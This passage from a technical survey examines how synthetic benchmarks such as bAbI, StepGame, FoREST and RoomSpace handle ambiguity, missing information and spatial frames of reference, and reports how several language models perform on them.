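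The pronoun convention let Lee and colleagues handle "he" by replacing it with the person named one sentence earlier. The convention about dropped objects replaces a judgment about whether an object is still where it was left, which depends on the object and the time that has passed, since a piano stays put for longer than an unlocked bicycle. The convention about places assumes that being in one rules out being in any other, but real places overlap and contain each other, so someone in the kitchen is also in the house.

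Linguists call sentences such as "Ducks lay eggs" *generics*. People accept this one as true even though no male duck lays eggs. bAbI treats every generic as a statement about all members of the group. Its induction task also does not distinguish properties that vary within a kind from those that don't. Most people who saw a single swan would conclude that other swans have webbed feet, but they would not infer one cat's colour from another's.

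A model that has not learned these conventions from training questions may answer that Greg's colour cannot be determined, a defensible answer that is scored as wrong.

### A lion that could be green or yellow

Even with the conventions, some bAbI items have no clear answer. One example is a story about lions that Lee and colleagues used to explain their program's few errors on induction. Bernhard, Julius, Lily and Brian are lions. Bernhard and Lily are green, and Julius, whose colour is given in the last sentence before the question, is yellow. The question is what colour Brian is, and the recorded answer is green.

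A reader who counts examples would answer green, because two of the three lions are green, while a reader who relies on the latest evidence would answer yellow. Relying on the latest evidence is always correct in bAbI's stories about people moving around.

The supporting facts stored with the answer are that Brian is a lion, that Lily is a lion and that Lily is green. The official evidence is therefore Lily alone, not a majority of the lions. But the same argument applied to Julius, a yellow lion, leads to the conclusion that Brian is yellow, and the story gives no reason to prefer Lily over Julius.

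The best memory network of 2015 nevertheless scored 100% on this task. It had evidently learned which answer the generator records in such cases, so its score doesn't show that it was better at induction than a reader who answers "yellow" or "I can't tell".

### Ambiguity, vagueness and missing information

The lion story leaves the answer open because the reader lacks a fact about Brian or a rule about lions, not because any word has two meanings. It helps to distinguish three ways a text can fail to settle an answer.

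An expression is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Spatial words such as "left" and "behind" can also be ambiguous, because their meaning depends on whose viewpoint is assumed.

An expression is *vague* when a single meaning of it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is the standard example, because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (2025) links these borderline cases to the sorites paradox. If someone is tall, a person one millimetre shorter seems tall too, but repeating this step 500 times leads from someone who is 190 centimetres tall to the conclusion that someone of 140 centimetres is also tall. A word can be both ambiguous and vague. Even when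 "harmful" clearly means emotionally harmful, it may be unclear whether a mild insult qualifies.

*Missing information* means that the text is clear but leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, define this formally. They treat a problem as a set of variables, constraints on them, some known values and a target variable y. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. This gives

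y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1,

and y remains unknown until someone supplies x₀, the number of eggs at the start. Ambiguity arises earlier, when a reader turns the words into equations and could arrive at several different sets of them.

Rewording can remove an ambiguity and an agreed threshold can remove vagueness, but only a further fact can supply missing information. A single question may need all three. The title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is a question from Natural Questions, a widely used benchmark. It does not specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. The recorded answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o was marked wrong for answering Leicester City. Huang and colleagues call all such questions "underspecified", whereas Li and colleagues reserve that word for missing information.

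### Sentences with several readings

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early test of whether language models notice ambiguity. It has 1,645 pairs of sentences, and the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Most datasets of this kind record one answer per pair, but AmbiEnt records an answer for every plausible reading, and 35% of its pairs have more than one answer. For example, "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but leaves it open if the sentence means only that both are married. Each ambiguous pair comes with a rewording for every reading.

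GPT-4 did best at producing such rewordings along with the matching answers. Crowdworkers accepted its output for 32% of a sample of 50 pairs, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own rewordings. GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers for 76% of the pairs of readings: that the sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second.

FLAN-T5, a smaller model, produced no acceptable sets of rewordings, but it did best of four models on a different test. Liu and colleagues measured whether a model assigns high probability to text that continues either reading of a sentence. FLAN-T5 reached 81% accuracy, compared with 33% for chance.

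These results predate the current models by several generations. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) used AmbiCoref, a set of 1,930 template-generated sentences with pronouns. About half are fairly clear, such as "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." The others are ambiguous, such as "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon." A model should name the person the pronoun refers to in the clear sentences and report that the others are ambiguous.

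| | Ambiguity recognised in ambiguous sentences (%) | Right person named in clear sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1, given only the question | 4 | 90 |
| Llama 3.1, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 6 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1, also asked to think step by step | 75 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, given only the question | 23 | 88 |
| GPT-4o, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 83 | 42 |
| GPT-4o, asked if "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 99.6 | 5 |
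| o3, allowed to answer "Ambiguous" | 73 | 42 |

No prompt made a model good at both clear and ambiguous sentences. Shore and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that people manage much better. The models' shift is real, but the scoring overstates how well people did. People chose from a five-point scale from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other. "Probably Matthew" counted as the right answer for a clear sentence, while "probably" either woman counted as recognising ambiguity in an unclear one. Someone who always answered "probably", and picked the right person in the clear sentences, would have scored 100% on both. When only "definitely" counted, people got 51% of the clear sentences right. The prompt that asked GPT-4o about "the ambiguity here" also implied that the sentence was ambiguous, which may explain most of the model's 99.6% score.

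Shore and colleagues also tried two such prompts on 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt items. The models recognised between 0% and 21% of the ambiguities, so a prompt that makes a model notice unclear pronouns may not help it notice other kinds of ambiguity.

A model can also recognise an ambiguity without acting on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the questions, the models typically gave an answer in more than 95% of responses. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models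 asked for clarification even less often when they were given Wikipedia passages.

The actual gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent success at recognizing ambiguity came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". In the other condition, the prompt told the models to answer, which discouraged them from asking a question in return. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also much less capable than the best models of 2026.

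### Questions with a missing fact

Missing information is easier to test exactly, because a benchmark designer can start with a complete problem and remove one fact. QuestBench does this with logic puzzles about Alice (the same family Zhang and colleagues used to study BERT), planning problems with blocks, and school maths problems. Each incomplete problem needs just one more fact to be solved, and the model has to choose the question that would obtain it. The planning set also includes problems that need no question.

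| Right question chosen (%) | Logic | Planning | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50 | 42 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37 | 47 | 85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 8 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 24 | 87 |
| Simple search on the formal problem, ten steps deep | 99.8 | 94 | 100 |

The maths problems are easier partly because they have three or four options on average, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. The experiments ended in March 2025, so newer models may do much better.

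Li and colleagues checked whether the models failed only because they could not solve the underlying problems. GPT-4o solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic puzzles, yet chose the right question for only 27% of them. They conclude that being able to solve a problem may not be enough to know what to ask. However, the check is lenient because the answer to a completed puzzle is either true or false, so a model can guess it correctly, especially when it has several versions to try. The planning problems provide stronger evidence, because models could reply "not sure" instead of giving a plan. That was the right reply for 41.8% of the problems, but GPT-4o gave it for only 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4.6%.

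Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They analysed answers from 83 participants who judged whether questions could be answered. The questions were maths problems from QuestBench and common-sense questions from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less reliably than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters did worse, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. The models also tended to write longer reasoning for the unanswerable questions, even though they needed at most about a quarter of it to identify the gap.

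Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for continuing to reason after establishing whether information was missing. The models' handling of unanswerable questions improved by 14.7% on average, and their reasoning became 44% shorter. The training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the models may have partly learned what missing information looks like in those benchmarks.

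### Words without a sharp boundary

bAbI avoids vagueness in its size task by asking whether one object is bigger than another or fits inside it, never whether an object is big. No rule can supply a right answer to the second kind of question, so researchers have to ask people. *VAQUUM* (2025) pairs pictures of objects with human judgments of how well statements using words such as "few" and "many" describe them. Models that process both images and text partly followed the human pattern, but how closely depended on the method of testing.

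In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), Claude Haiku converted ten words for intensity into numbers and gave different words similar values. This may be a weakness of the model, but it may also reflect how people use these words. The result is hard to interpret because the experiment did not include human judgments.

### Exact scoring and its cost

A simple calculation shows why benchmark designers remove ambiguity. Suppose that a share a of questions have two equally plausible readings, and that the answer key accepts only one. A reader who makes no mistakes but has to guess between the readings scores

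1 − a/2.

With a = 0.16 this is 92%, and with a = 0.53 it is about 73%. These values of a are the lowest and highest shares of underspecified questions that Huang and colleagues found in four standard benchmarks, 16% in TriviaQA and 53% in FRAMES. The shares are approximate because the language model that sorted the questions agreed with expert labels only 77% of the time.

Huang and colleagues had another model rewrite these questions to remove the uncertainty. GPT-4o's word-overlap score rose from 37% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 52% on HotpotQA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell slightly on TriviaQA. The gains are upper limits, since the rewriting model saw the right answers and could have added hints. The experiment also left out the passages that normally accompany HotpotQA questions, and this omission may have created some of the uncertainty. Still, many errors on natural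 benchmarks evidently come from the questions. bAbI largely avoids this problem, so its designers can be much more confident that a wrong answer comes from the system.

Because bAbI leaves out ambiguity, it does not test whether a system can choose between readings, notice that it cannot choose, or ask for a missing fact. Reading a letter or a contract requires all three abilities. A system could score 100% on bAbI and still misread Winograd's sentence about the councilmen.

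Of these ambiguities, those caused by missing facts are the easiest to add to a synthetic benchmark while keeping exact scoring. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for household tasks by removing details from an instruction, leaving, for example, "put a mug somewhere". It labels whether each instruction is incomplete, so a program can check whether the model was right to ask for clarification. bAbI's generator could do the same, since it already tracks what a reader could know. If it removed "Joe went to the playground" from the football story, it could mark the question about the football as unanswerable and accept "Where was Joe when he picked it up?" as the right response.

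Ambiguous sentences need human judgments as well. One approach is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's. If people give answer i with frequency pᵢ and the model gives it with frequency qᵢ, a simple measure of the difference is

d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

For the pair about John and Anna, five of nine crowdworkers chose "open" and four chose "contradiction". A model that always answers "open" has d = 0.44. A model that picks one of the two answers at random has d = 0.06, which is an excellent score even though the model may not detect any ambiguity.

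The distribution of answers can still show that a model is insensitive to ambiguity. On AmbiCoref, people agreed on an answer for 22% of the clear sentences and 9% of the ambiguous ones, whereas GPT-4o's repeated answers matched for 43% and 40%. Shore and colleagues interpret this as a weak response to ambiguity, though people may differ from one another for different reasons than runs of one model do.

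AmbiEnt's results support listing the readings instead. When nine crowdworkers judged each ambiguous pair, their agreement was only 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 after rewording separated the readings. Much of the disagreement therefore came from ambiguity in the sentences, and test designers can ask for each reading and its answer. For spatial descriptions, a grader could similarly accept any answer that fits a consistent layout.

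Researchers can also grade the clarifying question itself. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns ordinary question-answering items into conversations with a checklist of points the model should clarify. *LHAW* (2026) uses a language model to judge the questions models ask during long tasks. Of the attempts in which a model asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, and the Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

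How often to ask for clarification depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the most likely reading has probability p, a wrong guess causes a loss of L and asking causes a loss of c, then asking is worthwhile when (1 − p)L > c, assuming the reply resolves the ambiguity. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people carrying out instructions rarely asked about unclear references. They usually acted on one reading, which sometimes led to wasted work and a need for clarification later.

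## Relative spatial terms and the viewpoint they assume

"The ball is to the right of the car" has two possible meanings, although it looks as definite as any sentence in bAbI. "Right" can mean the car's right or the onlooker's, and these are opposite sides when the car faces the onlooker. Both readings are ordinary English, and nothing in the sentence indicates which one applies.

### Three frames of reference

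Levelt (1996), in *Perspective Taking and Ellipsis in Spatial Descriptions*, divides such descriptions into three parts. The *referent* is the thing the speaker is locating, here the ball. The *relatum* is the thing the speaker relates it to, here the car. The perspective system, or *frame of reference*, fixes what "right" means. The speaker chooses all three, so one scene allows many correct descriptions.

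*Molyneux's question* (1996), by the linguist Stephen Levinson, distinguishes three frames of reference. An *intrinsic* frame takes its directions from the reference object's own parts, such as the front of a car. A *relative* frame takes them from a viewer. An *absolute* frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south. The three can be compared using a scene in which a viewer looks north at a car that faces south, towards the viewer, with a ball to the east of the car.

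| Frame | What fixes the directions | Correct description of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The compass | The ball is east of the car |
| Intrinsic | The car's own front | The ball is to the left of the car |
| Relative | The viewer | The ball is to the right of the car |

Not every language uses all three. Li and colleagues mention Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language that has no words for "left" or "right" and mainly uses compass directions.

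A relative description involves one more participant than an intrinsic one. In *Why speakers mix perspectives*, Tversky, Lee and Mainwaring give the example of a fountain that is left of City Hall from the speaker's viewpoint, which relates the fountain, City Hall and the speaker. A semantic parser should therefore turn such a description into left(X, Y, V), where V is the viewer, instead of left(X, Y).

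The intrinsic and relative readings differ on different words depending on which way the car faces. In the scene above, the car faces the viewer, so the readings differ on left and right, but "in front of the car" means the side nearer the viewer in both. If the car faces away, the readings match on left and right but differ on front and back. If it stands sideways to the viewer, they differ on all four words.

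Even the relative frame allows more than one reading, because a tree or a ball has no front of its own. Speakers have to project one onto it, and languages do this differently. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists three conventions for doing so.

| Convention | "In front of the ball" | "To the right of the ball" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
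| Translated | Beyond the ball | On the viewer's right | Hausa |
| Rotated | Between viewer and ball | On the viewer's left | Tamil |
| Reflected | Between viewer and ball | On the viewer's right | English |

### A flat grid seen from one place

bAbI's positional task avoids all of this. According to Li and colleagues, its generator places three coloured shapes on a grid of five by five points, each next to the one before. The shapes have no fronts, nobody in the story looks at them, and "left", "right", "above" and "below" are simply the four directions on a page. The viewer V never changes, so the generator can leave it out and store left(X, Y).

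StepGame does the same with letters on a grid. It also treats "left" as a synonym for "west" and "top" as a synonym for "north". This merges the relative frame with the absolute one, which works for a map with north at the top but not for someone walking around a room. "Front" is harder to place on such a grid. Two models interpreted DecompSR's "front right corner" as the lower right, which matches the English convention that the front is the side nearer the viewer.

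The grid also fixes distances and angles. If A and C are both left of B, an ordinary reader cannot tell where A is relative to C. In StepGame, every "left" is exactly one step, so A and C are in the same spot and the answer is "overlap".

For half of StepGame's questions about entities two relations apart, the recorded answer is right only because all steps have the same length. Each of the benchmark's eight relations moves an entity by −1, 0 or 1 horizontally and by −1, 0 or 1 vertically. Of the 64 possible pairs of relations, 32 move an entity in opposite directions along at least one axis.

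Li and colleagues object that people do not use direction words this way. "A is east of B" does not normally imply a particular distance. The convention does give every question exactly one answer, which makes exact scoring possible.

### Where the rules of inference fail

Both benchmarks expect a solver to chain relations and to reverse them. Whether that is valid depends on the frame. Write p_A for the position of A, and let *l* be an arrow that points to the viewer's left. From one fixed viewpoint,

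A is left of B when (p_A − p_B) · l > 0.

Suppose A is left of B and B is left of C, so (p_A − p_B) · l > 0 and (p_B − p_C) · l > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (p_A − p_C) · l > 0, so A is left of C. "Left of" is therefore *transitive*.

The relation can also be reversed, so if A is left of B, then B is right of A. This holds because swapping the two positions and reversing the arrow leaves the inequality unchanged. In *Spatial language and converseness*, Burigo et al. (2016) credit this property to Levelt and define it as R(X, Y) ⇔ R⁻¹(Y, X), where R⁻¹ is the opposite relation.

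In the intrinsic frame, each relatum has its own arrow:

A is on B's left when (p_A − p_B) · l_B > 0.

The inequalities for B and C now contain different arrows, l_B and l_C, so adding them proves nothing. For example, four diners might sit round a table, all facing the centre, with Ben on Anna's left, Carla on Ben's left, David on Carla's left, and Anna on David's left. If the relation were transitive, Anna would be sitting on her own left. The inference already fails for Carla, who is directly across from Anna, and David is on Anna's right rather than her left.

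Reversing a relation, as in going from "A is to the right of B" to "B is to the left of A", can also fail. When two cars stand side by side and face opposite ways, each can be on the other's right. Burigo et al. point out the same problem with the intrinsic sense of "in front of", because two people face to face are each in front of the other and neither is behind.

A waiter looking at the table from one side can describe the same diners without these problems, because "left" then means the same direction for everyone. The rules that solve StepGame also assume a single viewpoint. A system could score 100% by applying them and still give wrong answers about who sits next to whom at dinner. These errors would not show up in its StepGame score, because no reference object in the benchmark has a left side of its own.

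### Does "left" include "above and to the left"?

Even with a fixed viewpoint, benchmarks can differ in which positions count as "right". In one bAbI story, a triangle is above a pink rectangle, and a blue square is to the left of the triangle. The question is whether the pink rectangle is to the right of the blue square, and the recorded answer is yes. With the triangle at (0, 0), the rectangle is at (0, −1) and the square at (−1, 0), so the rectangle is both to the right of the square and below it. In bAbI's questions, "right" evidently includes "lower right". StepGame lists the two as separate answers, so "right" would be marked wrong for this arrangement.

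The spatial words in the bAbI story have a narrower meaning than those in the question. "Above" has to mean directly above. If the triangle could be above the rectangle and far off to one side, the rectangle might lie to the left of the square, and the answer "yes" would not follow.

Lee and colleagues, whose hand-built program solved this task perfectly, had to write both meanings into their encoding. They gave each object a vector with four blocks, for above, below, left and right. A statement changes one block and copies the other three. With t for the triangle, p for the rectangle and b for the square, the story becomes

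- "The triangle is above the rectangle": t₁ = A p₁, and t₂, t₃, t₄ equal p₂, p₃, p₄
- "The square is left of the triangle": b₃ = L t₃, and b₁, b₂, b₄ equal t₁, t₂, t₄

where A and L are the matrices for "above" and "left". To check whether the rectangle is to the right of the square, the program tests whether p₄ = R b₄ or b₃ = L p₃. The second equation holds, because t₃ = p₃ and so b₃ = L t₃ = L p₃.

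The test does not use the blocks for above and below, so "right" in the question means to the right at any height. In the story, "above" means directly above, because the copying step t₃ = p₃ is valid only if the triangle and the rectangle share a column.

"Below" changes the second block and "above" the first, so the encoding does not produce reversal by itself either, and the program has to check two blocks for every question. The encoding also cannot undo a step. If a fourth object were to the right of the square, the blocks would place it both left and right of the triangle. The program's perfect score suggests that the task never depends on such a case.

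People's usage lies between bAbI's and StepGame's. Lee, Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research in which the region people accept as "left" was neither a quarter-circle nor a half-circle, and varied with the person and the situation. A benchmark with yes-or-no scoring has to set a fixed boundary, and a model that uses a different one will lose marks even if its reasoning is sound.

### Questions that name a viewpoint

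*FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) is a synthetic benchmark in which the viewpoint varies. It omits the absolute frame and divides the intrinsic and relative frames according to whether the referent is inside or outside the relatum. This gives four frames: external intrinsic, external relative, internal intrinsic and internal relative. Two properties of the relatum determine which of these are possible.

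| Case | Has a front | Can contain things | Possible frames | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Yes | No | External intrinsic, external relative | 792 |
| Box | No | Yes | External relative, internal relative | 120 |
| Car | Yes | Yes | All four | 128 |
| Pen | No | No | External relative | 488 |

The classification is debatable in places, since bags and suitcases count as objects that cannot contain anything.

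These 1,528 sentences form the ambiguous split, although the pen sentences have only one reading. For the clear split, Premsri and Kordjamshidi wrote out each reading separately by adding phrases such as "from the cow's perspective" or "inside and", which gave 2,824 sentences. If the relatum has a front, another sentence gives the direction it faces, which is needed to convert one viewpoint into the other. The model then answers a question about the direction from the camera's viewpoint or the relatum's by choosing left, right, front or back.

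In the ambiguous split, any answer that fits some valid reading counts as correct. If a cat is to the right of a dog from the camera's viewpoint, and the dog faces the camera, then the cat is on the dog's left, so both "right" and "left" are acceptable. This scoring is fair, but it makes the questions much easier. If all facings and directions are equally common, random guessing scores about 44% when the relatum has a front, compared with 25% when only one answer is right.

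Premsri and Kordjamshidi acknowledge that a program can always match one valid reading by repeating the direction word from the text. On clear questions, this copying works reliably only if the text and the question use the same viewpoint. If the viewpoints differ, the word stays the same in 4 of the 16 combinations of facing and direction, so copying scores 25%.

The table compares this copying program with three models from 2024. The last four columns cover the external frames of the clear split. Each arrow points from the viewpoint in the text to the viewpoint in the question.

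| Accuracy (%) | Ambiguous → camera | Ambiguous → relatum | Camera → camera | Relatum → relatum | Relatum → camera | Camera → relatum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 62 | 45 | 47 | 38 | 42 |
| Qwen2 72B | 96 | 80 | 95 | 89 | 35 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 91 | 80 | 89 | 45 | 47 |
| GPT-4o with guidance | 81 | 95 | 98 | 96 | 72 | 49 |

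Qwen2's scores are close to those of the copying program in almost every column, so its 96% on ambiguous questions is not evidence that it understands viewpoints. GPT-4o also scored 96%, but this is hardly better evidence, since the model got fewer than half of the questions right when it had to convert one viewpoint into another.

In the last row, GPT-4o received worked examples and first had to identify the viewpoint in the text, whether the referent was inside the relatum, and roughly how far away it was. This raised its accuracy on most clear questions but lowered it from 96% to 81% on ambiguous questions about the camera's viewpoint. Accuracy fell on these because GPT-4o now usually read the text from the relatum's viewpoint, which gave it the harder task of converting the direction, and it sometimes made a mistake. In the cow case, it used the relatum's viewpoint in 74% of the answers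 that revealed a reading, compared with 15% before.

By the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a right answer multiplies the odds that a system has the skill by at most 1/s, where s is the chance of answering correctly without it. A system that copies is always right on the ambiguous split, so s is 1 and a right answer there is no evidence of the skill over copying. On clear questions that require a conversion, s is about 0.25, so a right answer can multiply the odds by up to about 4.

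Accepting either reading also makes image generators look more accurate than they are. Premsri and Kordjamshidi had Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw the scenes and considered only the pictures in which both objects appeared. When the reference object had a front, the model placed the objects acceptably in 79% of these pictures if the sentence was ambiguous, and in 60% if it named a viewpoint.

Premsri and Kordjamshidi partly address the ambiguity by reporting which reading each model adopted, leaving out items where both readings lead to the same answer. These results are more informative than the accuracy. Results on the clear split also show that converting between viewpoints is harder in one direction. With the best prompts, GPT-4o reached 76% when converting from the relatum's viewpoint to the camera's, but only 53% the other way.

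### Viewpoints in pictures and in other languages

Even a model that can see the scene instead of imagining it has to choose a frame of reference. Lee, Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with COMFORT, a set of computer-generated pictures. In one series, a basketball moves around a car or another object with a clear front in ten-degree steps, while a woman stands to one side. In one picture, the ball is behind the car from the camera's viewpoint, to its left from the woman's, and to its right from the car's own. Nine models answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the ball was to the right of the car.

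When the question named no viewpoint, six of the nine clearly preferred the camera's, as English speakers tend to. Lee, Zhang and colleagues measured this by comparing a model's confidence in "yes" with an ideal curve. For a ball at an angle θ from the direction in question, the ideal value is

(1 + cos θ) / 2,

which is 1 in exactly that direction and 0 on the opposite side. GPT-4o's average error was 35 on a scale of 100 under the camera's frame and 51 under each of the other two. The three models without a preference often reported objects that were not in the picture, so their answers reveal little about space.

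The models were much worse at changing viewpoint on request. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time when the question specified the camera's viewpoint, but averaged about 51% when it specified the woman's or the car's. Guessing would give 50%, but so would ignoring the request and answering every question perfectly from the camera's viewpoint, because the woman and the car always face at a right angle to the camera's line of sight. The result therefore shows that the models did not adopt the new viewpoint, but it does not show how well they judged positions from the camera's.

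Lee, Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o the questions in 109 languages. In Tamil and Hausa too, its answers best matched the reflected convention used in English, although Tamil speakers prefer the rotated convention and Hausa speakers prefer the translated one. The test is rough because the questions were machine-translated and Hausa also permits the English-like reading of "in front of". Still, it suggests that a model can be fluent in a language without following its speakers' conventions for direction words.

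A newer benchmark, *MentalMap*, covers text in eight languages. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models read descriptions of simulated homes and answer questions at six levels. The lowest level tests single facts about objects. The fourth tests changes of viewpoint, such as converting a direction relative to someone's line of sight into a compass direction, and the fifth tests events that change the scene. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 89% on single facts, 26% on viewpoints and 57% on scene changes. GPT-4o scored 32% on viewpoints and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21%.

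These averages combine very different results. DeepSeek's 26% is the mean of 10% when it answered directly and 43% when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning instead lowered GPT-4o's score by 4 points. In direct answers, GPT-4o converted views into compass directions correctly 45% of the time and DeepSeek 1%. On a task about rotation, GPT-4o scored 2% and DeepSeek 0%.

The human comparison is even harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues gave some of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. People scored about 41% on the questions about events and 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages. Pan and colleagues conclude that plain text overloads working memory in both people and models. That may partly explain the scores, but people skipped many of the viewpoint questions, and skipped questions counted as wrong. Because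 the score was zero in every language, there may also be a problem with the questions or the required answer format. Since no one answered the viewpoint questions correctly, they cannot be used to show that models lack an ability that people have.

The study also cannot show whether a language's preferred frame affects the models. The languages fell into three groups by model score: English, German and Spanish; Chinese, Japanese and Korean; and Arabic and Thai. Pan and colleagues attribute this to how much text in each script the models had seen. But they also class the first group as favouring the relative frame and the second as favouring the intrinsic frame, so script and frame vary together. None of the thirteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may handle changes of viewpoint much better.

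### Stating a viewpoint and accepting every layout that fits

The simplest remedy for an unstated viewpoint is to state it. In *RoomSpace*, Li and colleagues' benchmark of simulated rooms, the reader imagines standing at the door in the southern wall and looking in. The story describes furniture as "to the left of" or "in front of" other furniture, as seen from the door. A second version uses compass directions on a plan of the room.

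Even so, readers can still misinterpret "in front of". In the paper's example, a counter top in the north-west is "in front of" a dining table in the centre, so the front is the side *farther* from the door, as in Hausa. A reader who follows the English convention would put the counter top nearer the door than the table, which contradicts the compass positions in the same story. If the story gave no compass positions, this mistake often wouldn't affect the answer, because the reader would also reverse "in front of" in the question.

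RoomSpace also drops the fixed distances of bAbI and StepGame, so a story may allow several layouts. Its scoring program counts an answer as correct if at least one layout fits both the answer and the facts in the story. To find one, it places the objects one at a time on a grid of 9 by 9 or 12 by 12 positions, backtracking whenever an object has no position left.

If A and C are both to the left of B, then A may be to the left of C, to its right, or in the same place. RoomSpace accepts all three answers, whereas StepGame accepts only "overlap". The formulas in RoomSpace's appendix follow StepGame in allowing "east" only for two objects in exactly the same row, at any distance, so most pairs of objects are north-east or south-east of each other.

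This rule keeps a careful reader from losing marks for a defensible answer, but it also makes guesses more likely to be marked correct. If m of the nine possible relations are consistent with the story, a random answer is right with probability m/9, which is 11% for one consistent relation and 33% for three. If the story does not connect the two objects at all, every answer is marked correct and the question tests nothing. Average scores on two sets of stories are therefore comparable only if m is similar in both.

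The rule also lets contradictions pass. A model could say that A is to the left of C and, when the question is reversed, that C is to the left of A. Each answer alone fits the story, but both can't be true of the same layout. A grader could catch this by adding each accepted answer to the story before checking the next one. A stricter test would ask for all the possible relations, which a model can't get right by considering only one layout.

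RoomSpace's yes-or-no questions avoid most of these problems. They ask whether a relation is possible, such as whether the fridge could be behind the shelving unit. Each question has one right answer even when the layout is not fully specified, because either some consistent layout contains that relation or none does. Li and colleagues used only these questions in their experiments, so they did not test how models perform when several answers are acceptable.

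The results do show that mixing viewpoints is hard in itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about equally well with compass directions and with directions seen from the door, as long as the story and the question used the same kind. Its accuracy fell when the story gave compass positions and the question asked about left and right from the door. The conversion is simple, since someone facing north has east on the right, but a benchmark that keeps to one viewpoint doesn't test it.

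## Whether models solve the same problem when it is worded naturally

RoomSpace's kitchens are closer to everyday life than StepGame's lettered points, but the two benchmarks also ask different questions about different layouts. If a model does worse on one of them, the cause could be the wording, the questions or the layouts. An experimenter can isolate the effect of wording with a matched rewording, which means writing each problem in two wordings, giving both to the model, and recording whether it solves both, one or neither.

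### Counting the answers that change

Averages can hide a large effect. In this invented example, two models each solve 80 of 100 problems written in template sentences and 80 of the same 100 written in natural sentences.

| Number of problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 78 | 64 |
| Right only in the template wording | 2 | 16 |
| Right only in the natural wording | 2 | 16 |
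| Wrong in both | 18 | 4 |

Model A's results hardly depend on the wording. Model B solves 32 problems in only one of the two wordings, which is the number expected if success in one wording were independent of success in the other (the chance of solving a problem in both would then be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

Because a model's output is partly random, some answers change even without a rewording. An experimenter can measure this by giving a model the same text twice. If Model B's answers also change on about 32 problems between two runs of the template version, they are unstable for reasons other than the wording.

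Pairing can also make small differences easier to detect. If a model solves b of n problems only in the template wording and c only in the natural wording, its accuracy is (b − c)/n higher in the template wording. When the wording has no overall effect, chance typically produces a difference of about √(b + c)/n, which is 2 percentage points for Model A and 5.7 for Model B. Chance would also typically produce a difference of 5.7 points between two unrelated sets of 100 problems, so pairing helps only if the model tends to solve the same problems in both wordings.

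### Rule sets in crowdworkers' words

An early test of natural wording used RoBERTa, a language model that Clark and colleagues had trained on generated facts and if-then rules. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from these, and anything that did not follow counted as false. It scored 99% on new generated problems with proofs of up to five steps.

Clark and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to creatively reword either the facts about one person or a single rule. One worker turned the facts that Alan is blue, rough and young into "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." The researchers assembled such rewordings into about 2,000 rule sets with 40,000 questions. The table shows accuracy by the number of rule applications in the proof, where 0 means that the text states the fact directly.

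| Accuracy (%) by depth of proof | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences | 100 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Reworded, no natural wording in training | 85.8 | 73.6 | 48.6 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
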